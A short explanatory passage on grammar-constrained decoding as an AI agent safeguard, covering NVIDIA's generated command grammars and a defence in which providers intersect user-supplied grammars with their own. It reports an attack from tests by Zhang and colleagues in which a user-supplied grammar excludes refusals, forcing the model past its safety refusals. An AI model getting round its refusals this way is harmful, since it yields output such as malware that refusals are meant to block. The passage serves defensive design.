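Even when the harm is visible in the string, someone has to write a rule to exclude it. NVIDIA's generated grammars describe what a command accepts. A grammar generated from the help text for `curl`, which transfers data over networks, may permit hundreds of options, so someone who knows what the agent is for has to cut the list down. NVIDIA advises developers to check that a grammar accepts known good commands and rejects known bad ones.

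A constraint also fails as a safeguard if the person it is meant to restrain can write it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker supplied a grammar that excluded refusals. A provider that accepts grammars from users could also enforce its own, so that the model can write only what both permit. If no output satisfies both, the server should reject the request before generation starts. This would protect a file tool or a refund tool, where the provider can list the safe calls. It wouldn't stop a user from getting malware under a Python grammar, because the provider has no grammar that separates malware from other programs.
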